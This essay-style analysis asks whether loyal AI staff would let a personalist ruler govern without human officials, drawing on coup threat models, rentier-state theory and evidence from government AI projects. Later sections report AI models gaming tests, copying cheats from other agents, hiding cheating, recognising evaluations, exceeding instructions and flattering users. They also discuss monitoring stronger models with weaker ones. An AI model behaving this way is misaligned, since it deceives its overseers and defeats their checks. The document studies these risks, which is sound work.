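Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would let a dictator replace the people he depends on with systems that obey only him, including, in time, the allies who helped him take power. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to produce income. These people have some power over him because they can refuse, strike or change sides.

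Forethought writes about how someone might seize power, including in a democracy, but its argument applies equally to running a state afterwards. Weber thought that continuous administrative work could not be done without officials. If Forethought is right, AI will make that possible.

The claim has two large conditions. First, the AI would have to surpass the best human experts in several fields, including public administration, and no existing system came close in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, especially at work done on a computer. Second, the AI would have to be loyal to one person. Forethought does not expect this by default, because courts, journalists and officials would press for systems that put the law first. In one of its scenarios, a popular president overrides that pressure and installs AI that prioritizes presidential orders. Officials resign in protest,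 but the judges allow it. A ruler like Niyazov, who appointed the judges and controlled the newspapers, would have met much less resistance.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers society, and on the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of decisions, could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. It could give a government far greater powers of surveillance and control, or strengthen private groups until the government had little influence.

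Personalist rule often produced a despotic state and an absent one in the same country. Mobutu could jail almost any politician in Kinshasa, yet his government was close to absent in much of the countryside. Bullock and colleagues fear that AI would make a despotic state more capable, which is a good reason for alarm in a free society. But where administration has decayed, a more capable state could also keep vaccination records and pay its teachers. AI might give a despot what Mann calls infrastructural power without making him bargain for it.

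### Able staff who do not want the ruler's job

In the earlier example of the loyalty-competence trade-off, an able official produced 100 units of work and a weaker one produced 60. If the ruler's loss from being overthrown, *L*, was large enough, he still chose the weaker official, who was less likely to betray him.

Now suppose he can use an AI system that also produces 100, and that its probability of acting against him, *q*, does not depend on its ability. It is worth 100 − *qL* to him. A less able system that produced 60 would be worth 60 − *qL*, which is 40 less whatever *L* is. He still faces some risk of betrayal, but that risk no longer gives him a reason to prefer the less able system.

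If *q* is 0.05, the same as for the weaker official, the gain depends on how frightened the ruler is:

| Ruler's loss if overthrown (*L*) | Best human official | AI system | Gain from using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (he can retire abroad) | 80 (the able one) | 95 | 15 |
| 1,000 (he expects to be hanged) | 10 (the weaker one) | 50 | 40 |

The frightened ruler gains more, and the work done for him rises from 60 to 100. This matters because rulers like him have done the most damage to their administrations by avoiding able people. He would also accept a system somewhat less loyal than his mediocre official, as long as *q* stayed below 0.09. The example leaves open the technical question of whether anyone can build a system that reliable and prove it to him.

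Egorov and Sonin's model of the dictator and his vizier changes even more, because an AI adviser that gains nothing by changing sides can use its judgement of enemies on the ruler's behalf. In the earlier example, the able vizier recognised 18 of the 20 strong enemies and raised 8 false alarms, while the mediocre one recognised 14 and raised 24. A loyal adviser with the able vizier's judgement would therefore warn the ruler of more real plots and give him fewer reasons to arrest harmless people.

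With AI staff, the ruler would also not need to reshuffle officials and duplicate agencies, as Migdal's insecure leader does, weakening capable organisations. A tax office run by software has no director whom grateful citizens might prefer as president. The ruler could leave the office alone for twenty years, and it would keep its records and experience. He would also have less need to fill posts with relatives, as Macías did.

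All this assumes the AI systems do not work together against the ruler. Human officials form factions because they have careers, relatives and friends to protect, and because each hopes to do better under another ruler. AI staff would lack those particular motives. If they are actually loyal, they cannot be a rival faction, however many ministries they run.

The nearest precedent is the foreign experts whom Gulf monarchies could hire for their ability because they posed little threat. AI staff would also fill posts that no Gulf ruler would have given to a foreigner, such as head of intelligence. The precedent suggests that rulers would choose AI staff for ability, but a Gulf ruler's family could remove him, so it does not show what would happen under a ruler whom nobody could remove.

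### Salaries, bribes and lost experts

Officials in Zaire charged the public because they could not live on their salaries, but AI staff do not need a salary to support themselves or a family. The government would still have to pay for computing, electricity and network connections, and a bankrupt treasury might fail to do so. The software would then stop and the ruler would find out that day, whereas an unpaid clerk may stay at his desk for years selling worthless permits.

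Zahid Hasnain, the lead author of a study of public employees, told the World Bank (2026) that governments in developing countries are generally understaffed but not necessarily underpaid. Public employees earn about 20% more on average than comparable people in private jobs. Yet according to the World Bank's *Public Workforce Performance and Prosperity*, 47% of civil servants surveyed in Ethiopia had witnessed unethical practices, and in Brazil 33% had done so within three years. Paying officials properly would therefore not end corruption. An AI clerk has no use for money, so replacing an official with one would remove the person who takes the bribe.

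People would still enter the data, maintain the machines and write the instructions, and a businessman who can't bribe the software may bribe one of them. Such a bribe might even buy more than before, because one changed instruction would apply to every case in the country. But there would be far fewer people to watch than in Mobutu's civil service of 600,000 names.

AI staff would also take no part in the bargaining over bonuses that now absorbs Congolese ministries, because they would not seek a share of the payroll. They could find employees who exist only on paper by comparing the payroll with death records, bank accounts and school registers, if the country still keeps those records.

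The loss of trained people is the cause AI would remove most completely. A ruler who inherited as few trained officials as Obiang did in 1979 could install AI staff within months instead of waiting a generation for replacements, and the AI staff could not emigrate. He would not run short of them either. The world has about 400 million public employees, and Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run at least a billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times a person's hours, if the systems need no more computation than a human brain.

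Newly installed AI staff would still lack knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which family owns a field or which bridge floods. In Equatorial Guinea, the refugees had taken much of that knowledge with them, and AI staff would have had to ask the people who stayed.

### Which administrative work software can do

AI is best suited to keeping records and deciding individual cases, which take up most of the day for Weber's official. A system can check a pension claim against the rules, record its reasons and treat the next claimant the same way, at any hour and in any language the country uses. But it needs records to work from, and where decay is advanced, births and land sales have gone unregistered for years. People would have to visit villages to collect that information before the system could decide cases.

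Revenue work also consists largely of comparing documents, such as a firm's tax return with its customs declarations, or a landlord's stated income with the rents that tenants report. The World Bank finds that tax administration in poorer countries takes many staff and that most revenue offices have too few, especially specialists. AI could fill the specialist roles, which might weaken one of the reasons a ruler with oil neglects his people. The clinics in the earlier example pay for themselves only if the government collects at least 20% of the extra output, and Equatorial Guinea collects about 3%. Cheap and competent tax collection would make healthy farmers more valuable to the ruler, but even at the African average of about 16%, the government would recover only four-fifths of the clinics' cost.

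Bullock and colleagues describe an evaluation that shows the limits of good detection in a tax office. A government used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it flagged did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for acting on the model's results and was slow and inconsistent in following up. This could be an argument for giving AI more authority, since AI staff able to block refunds and send out demands would have acted sooner. But a person still had to visit the addresses to confirm that there was no firm there.

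When the state buys goods or building work, AI can draft the specifications, compare bids with market prices and notice that two competing companies have the same owner. It can't tell from the documents whether the builder mixed too much sand into the concrete.

An AI inspector depends on what people and instruments send it. It can study satellite images of a road or photographs of a pharmacy's shelves, and it can look for suspiciously good results. A system with access to the delivery log and the test results would immediately have caught the Magdanly laboratory's results for swabs it had never received, unless the staff had falsified the log as well. The World Bank reports that monitoring government workers by mobile phone, combined with incentives, reduced absenteeism in India, Pakistan and Uganda. It adds that getting doctors and teachers to turn up does not make them work well, and that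 too much monitoring can discourage them.

AI staff can draft a law, find the older laws it contradicts and estimate whom it will affect, all without inspectors. An AI adviser has no job to lose, so it could at least have given Niyazov an honest estimate of what dismissing the health workers would do.

The World Bank found that many governments have bought good personnel and payroll systems but use them mainly to process payments rather than to see where staff are missing. In surveys in Ethiopia, Kosovo and the Argentine province of Mendoza, resistance from managers and staff was one of the main obstacles to new technology. AI staff would not resist, but the officials they replaced would have good reason to, and the ruler would depend on those officials until they had handed over their files and explained their work.

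### Teachers, nurses and robots

Most public employees do not do desk work. The World Bank's *Worldwide Bureaucracy Indicators* (2021) draws on household and labour surveys from 2000 to 2018. On average, 49% of a country's public employees worked in education (30%) or health care (19%). Another 35% worked in public administration, which includes soldiers, police and courts, and the remaining 16% worked in everything else, from construction to water supply.

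Some employees in schools and hospitals are clerks, and many in "public administration" carry guns or drive vehicles. The third column below shows the assumed fraction of each group whose work needs hands or physical presence. The fourth is that fraction multiplied by the World Bank's share for the group.

| Group | Share of public employees | Assumed share doing hands-on work | Hands-on workers as a share of all public employees |
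|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Health care | 19% | 80% | 15% |
| Public administration, with police and defence | 35% | 50% | 18% |
| Other | 16% | 75% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | | about 69% |

On these assumptions, software alone could replace at most about three public employees in ten. If the hands-on share of public administration were 30% or 70% instead of 50%, the hands-on share of all public jobs would be about 62% or 76%. More recent figures support a similar conclusion. Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain (2026), in *Do policymakers underappreciate public employment?*, put half of all public jobs in services such as education, health, social security and public safety, and only 20% in the public administration that oversees policy. Their categories are different, so the two sets of shares cannot be combined.

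A ruler could use the savings from automating desk work to hire more people for hands-on work. According to Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain, low-income countries have 23 public employees per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 87 in high-income countries. A poor country of five million would then have about 115,000. If AI replaced the 31% who do desk work and the government spent their wages on teachers and nurses at the same average pay, the number of hands-on workers in schools and clinics could rise by 80%, from about 45,000 to 81,000, before subtracting the cost of the AI. This would greatly improve the country's services, but it would still be far behind a rich country of the same size, which would have about 435,000 public employees. The World Bank found that more than a third of public employees in high-income countries worked in health care by 2018, so the rich country would have some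 145,000 people in health care alone.

AI could also make the remaining staff better at their jobs. Herrera Gutierrez and Hasnain report that most teachers in low- and middle-income countries are not proficient in the subjects they teach, and that doctors tested in nine African countries made the right diagnosis only 67% of the time. In 2025, the clinic company Penda Health and the AI developer OpenAI studied almost 40,000 patient visits in Kenya, at clinics that already had trained staff, medicines and electricity. Clinicians who had an AI system check their notes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't, but their patients were not measurably more likely to recover.

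The ruler most fears officials who command troops, control money or gather intelligence, and much of their work is handling information. He could therefore automate the treasury and the ministries. He would still need many human teachers and nurses, but they hold none of these powers, so he would have no political reason to choose them for their loyalty. They could still strike or emigrate, so the parts of the state that citizens see most would still depend on people.

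Robots could change this only slowly. In 2026 they do best at repetitive tasks in places laid out or mapped for them. The robot maker Figure reported in late 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. Drones have delivered blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016. Bathing a patient, calming a class of six-year-olds or repairing a village pump is much harder for robots, because every case is different and a mistake can hurt someone.

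Robots would also be expensive for a poor state. Forethought cites a 2025 estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour, which might fall below $1 with mass production. At 160 hours a month, that is $2,880 now and perhaps $160 later. The head of an office in the Congolese civil service had a base salary of $127 a month in 2024. A robot can work longer hours than a person, so the later price might be worth paying, but only for a robot that can do all of a nurse's work, and none exists yet.

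### What governments have got from AI so far

No one has yet run a state alone through AI staff. The evidence so far comes from governments that have added AI to ordinary civil services, and they have announced much more than they have achieved.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the cabinet minister in charge of public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders completely free of corruption. According to Tirfax News, Rama also said that AI would power 95% of the procurement process by 2026.

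That did not happen. In a speech given while ministers were discussing the 2027 budget, and published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. The system will assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. Diella will help write specifications and assess bids, but people will continue to make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

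According to the government's figures, Albania's procurement had already improved without Diella. Contracts negotiated without an open call fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the year before Rama's speech. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But a second bid doesn't prove that there was competition if bidders or officials fixed the outcome, and prosecutors suspect that this happened at the agency that built Diella.

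IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency behind Diella, the AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted. The contract for Diella is not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a businessman and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If so, an incorruptible evaluator would not have been enough to prevent the rigging, because the criminals could still pressure other bidders.

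The United States cut government staff before it had software to do their work. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, lost about a quarter of its employees in the first months of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, the agency's internal watchdog. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that May that better technology, including AI, would help maintain collections. Audits take years, so any loss of revenue will take years to appear in full.

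A member of the government's cost-cutting team wrote an AI tool to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, and it marked more than 2,000. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The engineer who wrote it told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow its recommendations. Newer models would misread fewer figures, but no model could have assessed pages it never received. Only people who knew the contracts could see that the list was wrong.

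In British trials, users reported larger gains from AI assistants than evaluators found. In a trial with 20,000 civil servants, users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial in 2025 and found satisfied users but no solid evidence that they had become more productive. Both trials gave officials an assistant without changing their jobs, so they provide little evidence about AI staff that handle a case from start to finish.

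The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans of any autocracy for using AI in government. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that uses AI to track the effects of laws and propose amendments, which the government expected to make law-making up to 70% faster. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automate all its government processes by 2027. These are targets, and human ministers still approve the laws. The Emirates began with reliable records, well-paid staff and one of the most capable administrations of any dictatorship. If the plans succeed, they will show that AI can improve a state that already works, which is much easier than replacing the officials whom a ruler like Macías has killed or driven out.

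## Which causes would remain, and which would be new

Niyazov's officials dismissed nurses because he told them to, and Macías wanted a country without modern medicine. Able and loyal AI staff would have carried out both men's wishes more thoroughly. A state run by one person with AI staff could therefore lose its clinics and schools even without the usual trouble with officials. It would also face some dangers that Mobutu never did.

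### Income from AI compared with income from oil

According to the rentier-state argument, a ruler with oil can neglect his people because he does not need their taxes. Drago and Laine (2025) extend this argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did most jobs for less than a person's wage, educating a child would no longer bring the state a future taxpayer. Revenue would come from whoever owned the AI, which in a one-person state would be the ruler or firms he controlled.

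Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, staff the ministries and guard the ruler, but AI and robots could eventually fill all those jobs. An oil state also has a reason to develop other industries, because oil, unlike AI, runs out.

The clinics in the earlier invented example cost 10 a year and raised the output of farms and shops by 50. If AI cut the value of that extra output to 5, a government that took 30% of it would get back 1.5, about what it would get today at Equatorial Guinea's tax rate. But AI might make clinics cheaper too, and at a cost of 1 they would pay for themselves again. Getting the cost that low could take a long time. If four-fifths of health care is hands-on work, as assumed earlier, automating the rest would only cut the cost to about 8, and cutting it further would require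 robots that can nurse patients.

Until robots can do manual work, a ruler will also have reason to keep farmers and builders healthy. The value of workers and the cost of clinics should therefore fall partly together, though not necessarily at the same speed. A machine that digs copper is easier to build than one that sets a child's broken arm, so a ruler might stop needing miners years before he could staff a clinic cheaply.

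A ruler might also pay for services that bring him nothing, out of vanity or decency, if they cost very little. In Turkmenistan, however, Niyazov dismissed 15,000 health workers who, at $40 a month each, would have cost about $7.2 million a year, not much more than his new water park. Still, with AI staff a ruler would avoid the political risk of letting a capable person run the health service, so he might leave clinics running even if he had no interest in them.

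Some oil rulers have provided services because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power during a rebellion, and Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers under such threats build welfare states to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt this would happen under advanced AI, because surveillance could find rebels early and armed drones could defeat them. This is the strongest part of their case, since automated force would weaken almost everyone who has pushed oil rulers to provide services.

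The comparison with oil is less convincing for small, poor dictatorships. Unlike oil in the ground, an AI system loses value whenever a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Most such countries also have no AI to sell. Turkmenistan might sell gas-fired electricity to data centres, but it would have to buy its AI from abroad. For a ruler in that position, AI is an expense. It would make him less dependent on his people mainly by letting him run gas fields or mines with fewer workers.

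### Ruinous orders

Niyazov's decree on the health workers took more than seven weeks to come into force, and officials never fully carried out his order to close the provincial hospitals. AI staff could have stopped paying all 15,000 workers in an afternoon.

A bad instruction carried out at that speed can do a lot of harm, as Australia's government learned with much simpler software. From 2015 its "Robodebt" scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any benefits that seemed too high as a result. The method was unlawful, and it gave wrong results for many people with irregular work. The automated system raised about 20,000 such cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously raised in a year. Lawyers, journalists and court cases brought the scheme down within a few years, but Niyazov would have faced no such opposition.

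Whether an AI adviser would have warned him depends on its training, and the evidence from existing models is mixed.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and these refusals are fairly reliable. The security company Gray Swan tests these refusals by trying to trick models into helping. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But a decree dismissing nurses looks like an ordinary budget cut, which no developer trains a model to refuse.

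When the wrongdoing is more ordinary, models have been more obedient than people. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had people and language models carry out tasks on someone else's behalf. When told to cheat outright for money, the models were much more likely to comply than the people were. Those models are now old, and explicitly forbidding them to cheat made them comply less often.

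Models also tend to flatter their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised almost anything people said. OpenAI blamed training that had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. The problem persists. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 complaints about AI agents, of which an AI classifier labelled 328 as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they probably understate the problem, since people are more likely to report a deleted file than excessive praise.

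In a one-person state, the ruler would be the only user whose approval mattered. Niyazov's ministers avoided unwelcome subjects because he might jail them. An AI adviser could become just as useless, even without fear, if the ruler had engineers retrain it whenever it annoyed him. He could guard against this by having a separate AI system argue against every decree before it took effect, but he would still have to listen. The Shah's economists were right about the oil money, and he overruled them. Good advice would help most when a ruler does not understand what his order will do, but it would not have changed the mind of Macías, who wanted the doctors gone.

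### How many cases one person can decide

No set of rules covers every case. Suppose each person in a country of five million has ten dealings with the state a year, such as a clinic visit, a tax payment or a permit. That makes about 137,000 dealings a day. If one in a hundred doesn't fit the rules, someone has to decide about 1,370 exceptions a day. A ruler who spent ten hours a day on them, at five minutes each, could decide 120, or about 9%. At half an hour each, which is still quick for a disputed land title, he could decide 20. In a country of 50 million, even 120 a day would be less than 1% of the exceptions.

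AI staff would decide the cases the ruler didn't see. All rulers delegate, but here the AI staff would also choose which 120 cases the ruler saw. The officials Weber described gained power over their ministers through their knowledge of the files, and AI staff would have that knowledge of every file. Even if the AI staff had no interests of their own, their guesses about the ruler's wishes would settle most of the country's hard cases.

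AI developers already rely on AI in this way. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched for tests in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person reading 120 a day would have needed 210 years to read them all. An earlier AI search had missed a set of transcripts that included another incident.

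The ruler could instead give general instructions and check a random sample of decisions. If he read 20 a day and one decision in 100 went against his wishes, he would find an example about every five days and could correct the instruction behind it. He would need about 500 days to find a fault that affected one decision in 10,000, and by then it would have affected nearly 7,000 people.

A ruler's inattention might sometimes be useful. Many of Turkmenistan's clinics declined because Niyazov took no interest in them, but some of the worst damage came when he did take an interest. AI staff could keep a vaccination programme going for years without the ruler thinking about it, as long as its budget was safe and its instructions still made sense.

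The ruler's information would probably improve less than he expected. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that real threats to a regime are rare. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more plotters. The data are also poor, because frightened citizens hide their opinions and officials adjust figures to please their superiors. Processing these figures by computer makes them look more precise than they are. In 2022 officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Replacing officials with AI should remove the distortion caused by adjusted figures, because AI staff would have no careers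 to protect. Citizens would be as frightened as before, though fear distorts a count of vaccinated children much less than a measure of loyalty.

### Whether the ruler could trust abler systems

In the earlier example, AI staff solved the loyalty-competence trade-off because an AI system's probability of acting against the ruler, *q*, did not depend on its ability. Suppose instead that the ruler can check a simple system thoroughly, so its *q* is 0.01, but cannot follow what an abler one is doing, so its *q* is 0.06. If the abler system produces 100 and the simple one 60, he does better with the simple one whenever his loss from being overthrown, *L*, is greater than 800. A ruler who expects to be hanged, with an *L* of 1,000, can expect 50 from the simple system and 40 from the abler one, so he chooses the simple one for the same reason that he chose the weaker official.

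Even the companies that build the most advanced models find it hard to show that those models are trustworthy. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that report for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree with the conclusion, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

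METR's reasoning resembles Egorov and Sonin's account of the mediocre vizier, who stays loyal only because he is not able enough to profit from treason. If limited ability is the main reason to trust AI systems, they will become less trustworthy as they become able to run a state. A disloyal system could pass every loyalty test if it could tell tests from real work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

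The METR review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The review also concerned catastrophic harm, which takes much more ability than cheating in a tax office. There are signs that unwanted behaviour does not disappear as models improve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a model that exceeded its instructions in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real organisations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found such behaviour more often in a new OpenAI model than in its predecessors.

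The ruler could use a simple AI system he trusts to monitor a more capable one he doesn't trust. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this idea in 2023. A weaker model rated how suspicious a stronger model's computer code looked, and trusted people would then check the few pieces rated most suspicious. This caught most of the stronger model's attempts to insert hidden flaws. The method should work less well as the gap in ability between the two systems grows.

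### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

An administration can decay even if none of its staff want to overthrow the ruler. The health workers at Magdanly met their quotas by falsifying records. AI systems sometimes do something similar, called reward hacking, when they pass the check on their work without doing the work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) learn to cheat from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others could open a file of their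 teammates' earlier work, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. When Vaid planted a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

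These experiments pushed the agents toward cheating more than ordinary office work would. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with an impossible test. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. Most experiments also used a single OpenAI model, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

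*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), an informal check by a software engineer, fits that last result. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. AI staff that behaved this way would not add to an office's false records, but they might leave the existing ones in place.

Some agents do report cheating. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grading, and its trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported it. Vaid notes that the agents who reported it had no way to stop it. In a one-person state, such reports would have to go either to the ruler, who already has more cases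 than he can read, or to other AI staff.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated work environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. The table combines the tracker's rates with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

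| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least, which is evidence that more capable systems are not always less trustworthy. However, it may have scored well because it is better at recognising tests. The rates cannot be applied directly to government work, because every test scenario gives the agent an opportunity to cheat. If one in a hundred of the 137,000 daily dealings offered such an opportunity, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 11 a day and Grok 4.7 in about 700. Either number would be a great improvement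 on an administration like Mobutu's.

Cheating is harder to correct when the system hides it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. None of these tests measured whether a model is loyal to a particular person, which a frightened ruler would most want to know.

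### The same mistake in every office

Different human clerks make different mistakes. If each of 1,000 clinics has its own clerk and each clerk has a 5% chance of ordering the wrong drug, about 50 clinics will get the wrong drug. If one AI model places all the orders and has the same 5% chance of error, usually no clinic will get the wrong drug, but one time in twenty all 1,000 will. The average number of errors is the same, but the AI's error is harder to notice because there are no clinics with the right drug to compare against.

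A shared error is easier to correct once someone finds it, since one change fixes it in every office on the same day. The ruler could also use models from several developers and look for disagreements, but this would miss errors that the models share. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

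### Chips, electricity and engineers

A ruler with AI staff would need foreign chips, as Mobutu needed foreign lenders and troops. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted exports of them since 2022. If the ruler's chips last five years and he replaces a fifth of them each year, an embargo would leave him with 60% after two years and none after five. If he rents AI from a foreign company, the company could cut him off in a day.

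He could protect himself by storing spare chips and running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines. Most clerical work does not need the newest model. But InternetUA reports that open-weight models were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's tests, so independence from foreign suppliers might leave him with a less reliable system.

The machines also need steady electricity and regular maintenance. A ruler might fail to pay for these even with an obvious interest in doing so. Mobutu had an equally obvious interest in maintaining Gécamines, and he let it deteriorate.

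A breakdown would be harder to recover from than in a state with human staff. Turkmenistan's dismissed teachers could go back to work after Niyazov's death because they still knew how to teach. If AI had assessed a country's taxes for fifteen years, hardly anyone would remember how to do it by hand. The tax office could work well until it lost its computers, and then too few people would know how to reopen it. The ruler could keep some trained officials in reserve, but he would have to pay and trust the kind of people he had used AI to replace.

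The ruler would also need a few engineers who could change the system's instructions, and each might have more power than any of Mobutu's generals. If each of 20 engineers has a 1% chance of turning against him in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If every change needs two engineers to approve it, at least two would have to turn, and the chance falls to about 1.7%. These estimates hold only if the engineers decide independently, and people who work together every day may not.

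The trade-off between loyalty and competence therefore remains for the engineers, whose incompetence would harm the ruler most. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests one way a ruler might avoid it. New industries can produce new elites whose success depends on the leader, and Kaire thinks this may be happening in China, where Xi Jinping has centralised control over AI and the state has disciplined the more independent technology entrepreneurs. But China has a large technology industry. In a small, poor country, engineers good enough to run the state could usually earn far more abroad, so their success would depend less on the leader.

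### When the ruler dies

When Niyazov died, his officials could choose a successor. AI staff that obeyed only one person would have nobody to obey after that person died. They might stop working, or keep applying his last instructions, including the bad ones, until someone managed to take control of them.

A ruler's illness could cause problems for longer than his death would. In 1987 Tunisia's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had doctors certify that the ageing president, Habib Bourguiba, was unfit to govern, and took his place. AI staff loyal to a ruler with dementia might carry out his orders for years. A ruler could tell them in advance to stop obeying him if certain doctors declared him unfit, but those doctors could then remove him at any time.

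Naming an heir creates a similar danger, because the heir gains from the ruler's early death. In an ordinary dictatorship, an impatient heir needs the support of officers and ministers, and some of them may warn the ruler. If control of the AI staff passed to the heir automatically, he would need no supporters. The ruler could order the AI staff to investigate his death before accepting a new ruler, which would deter an heir who doubted he could hide the murder.

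If the handover worked, the successor would have a great advantage over Berdimuhamedov or Obiang. Like Weber's bureaucracy, AI staff could work for the new ruler from the first day, with every file intact. But that would also make the state more attractive to anyone who thought he could seize control of the system.
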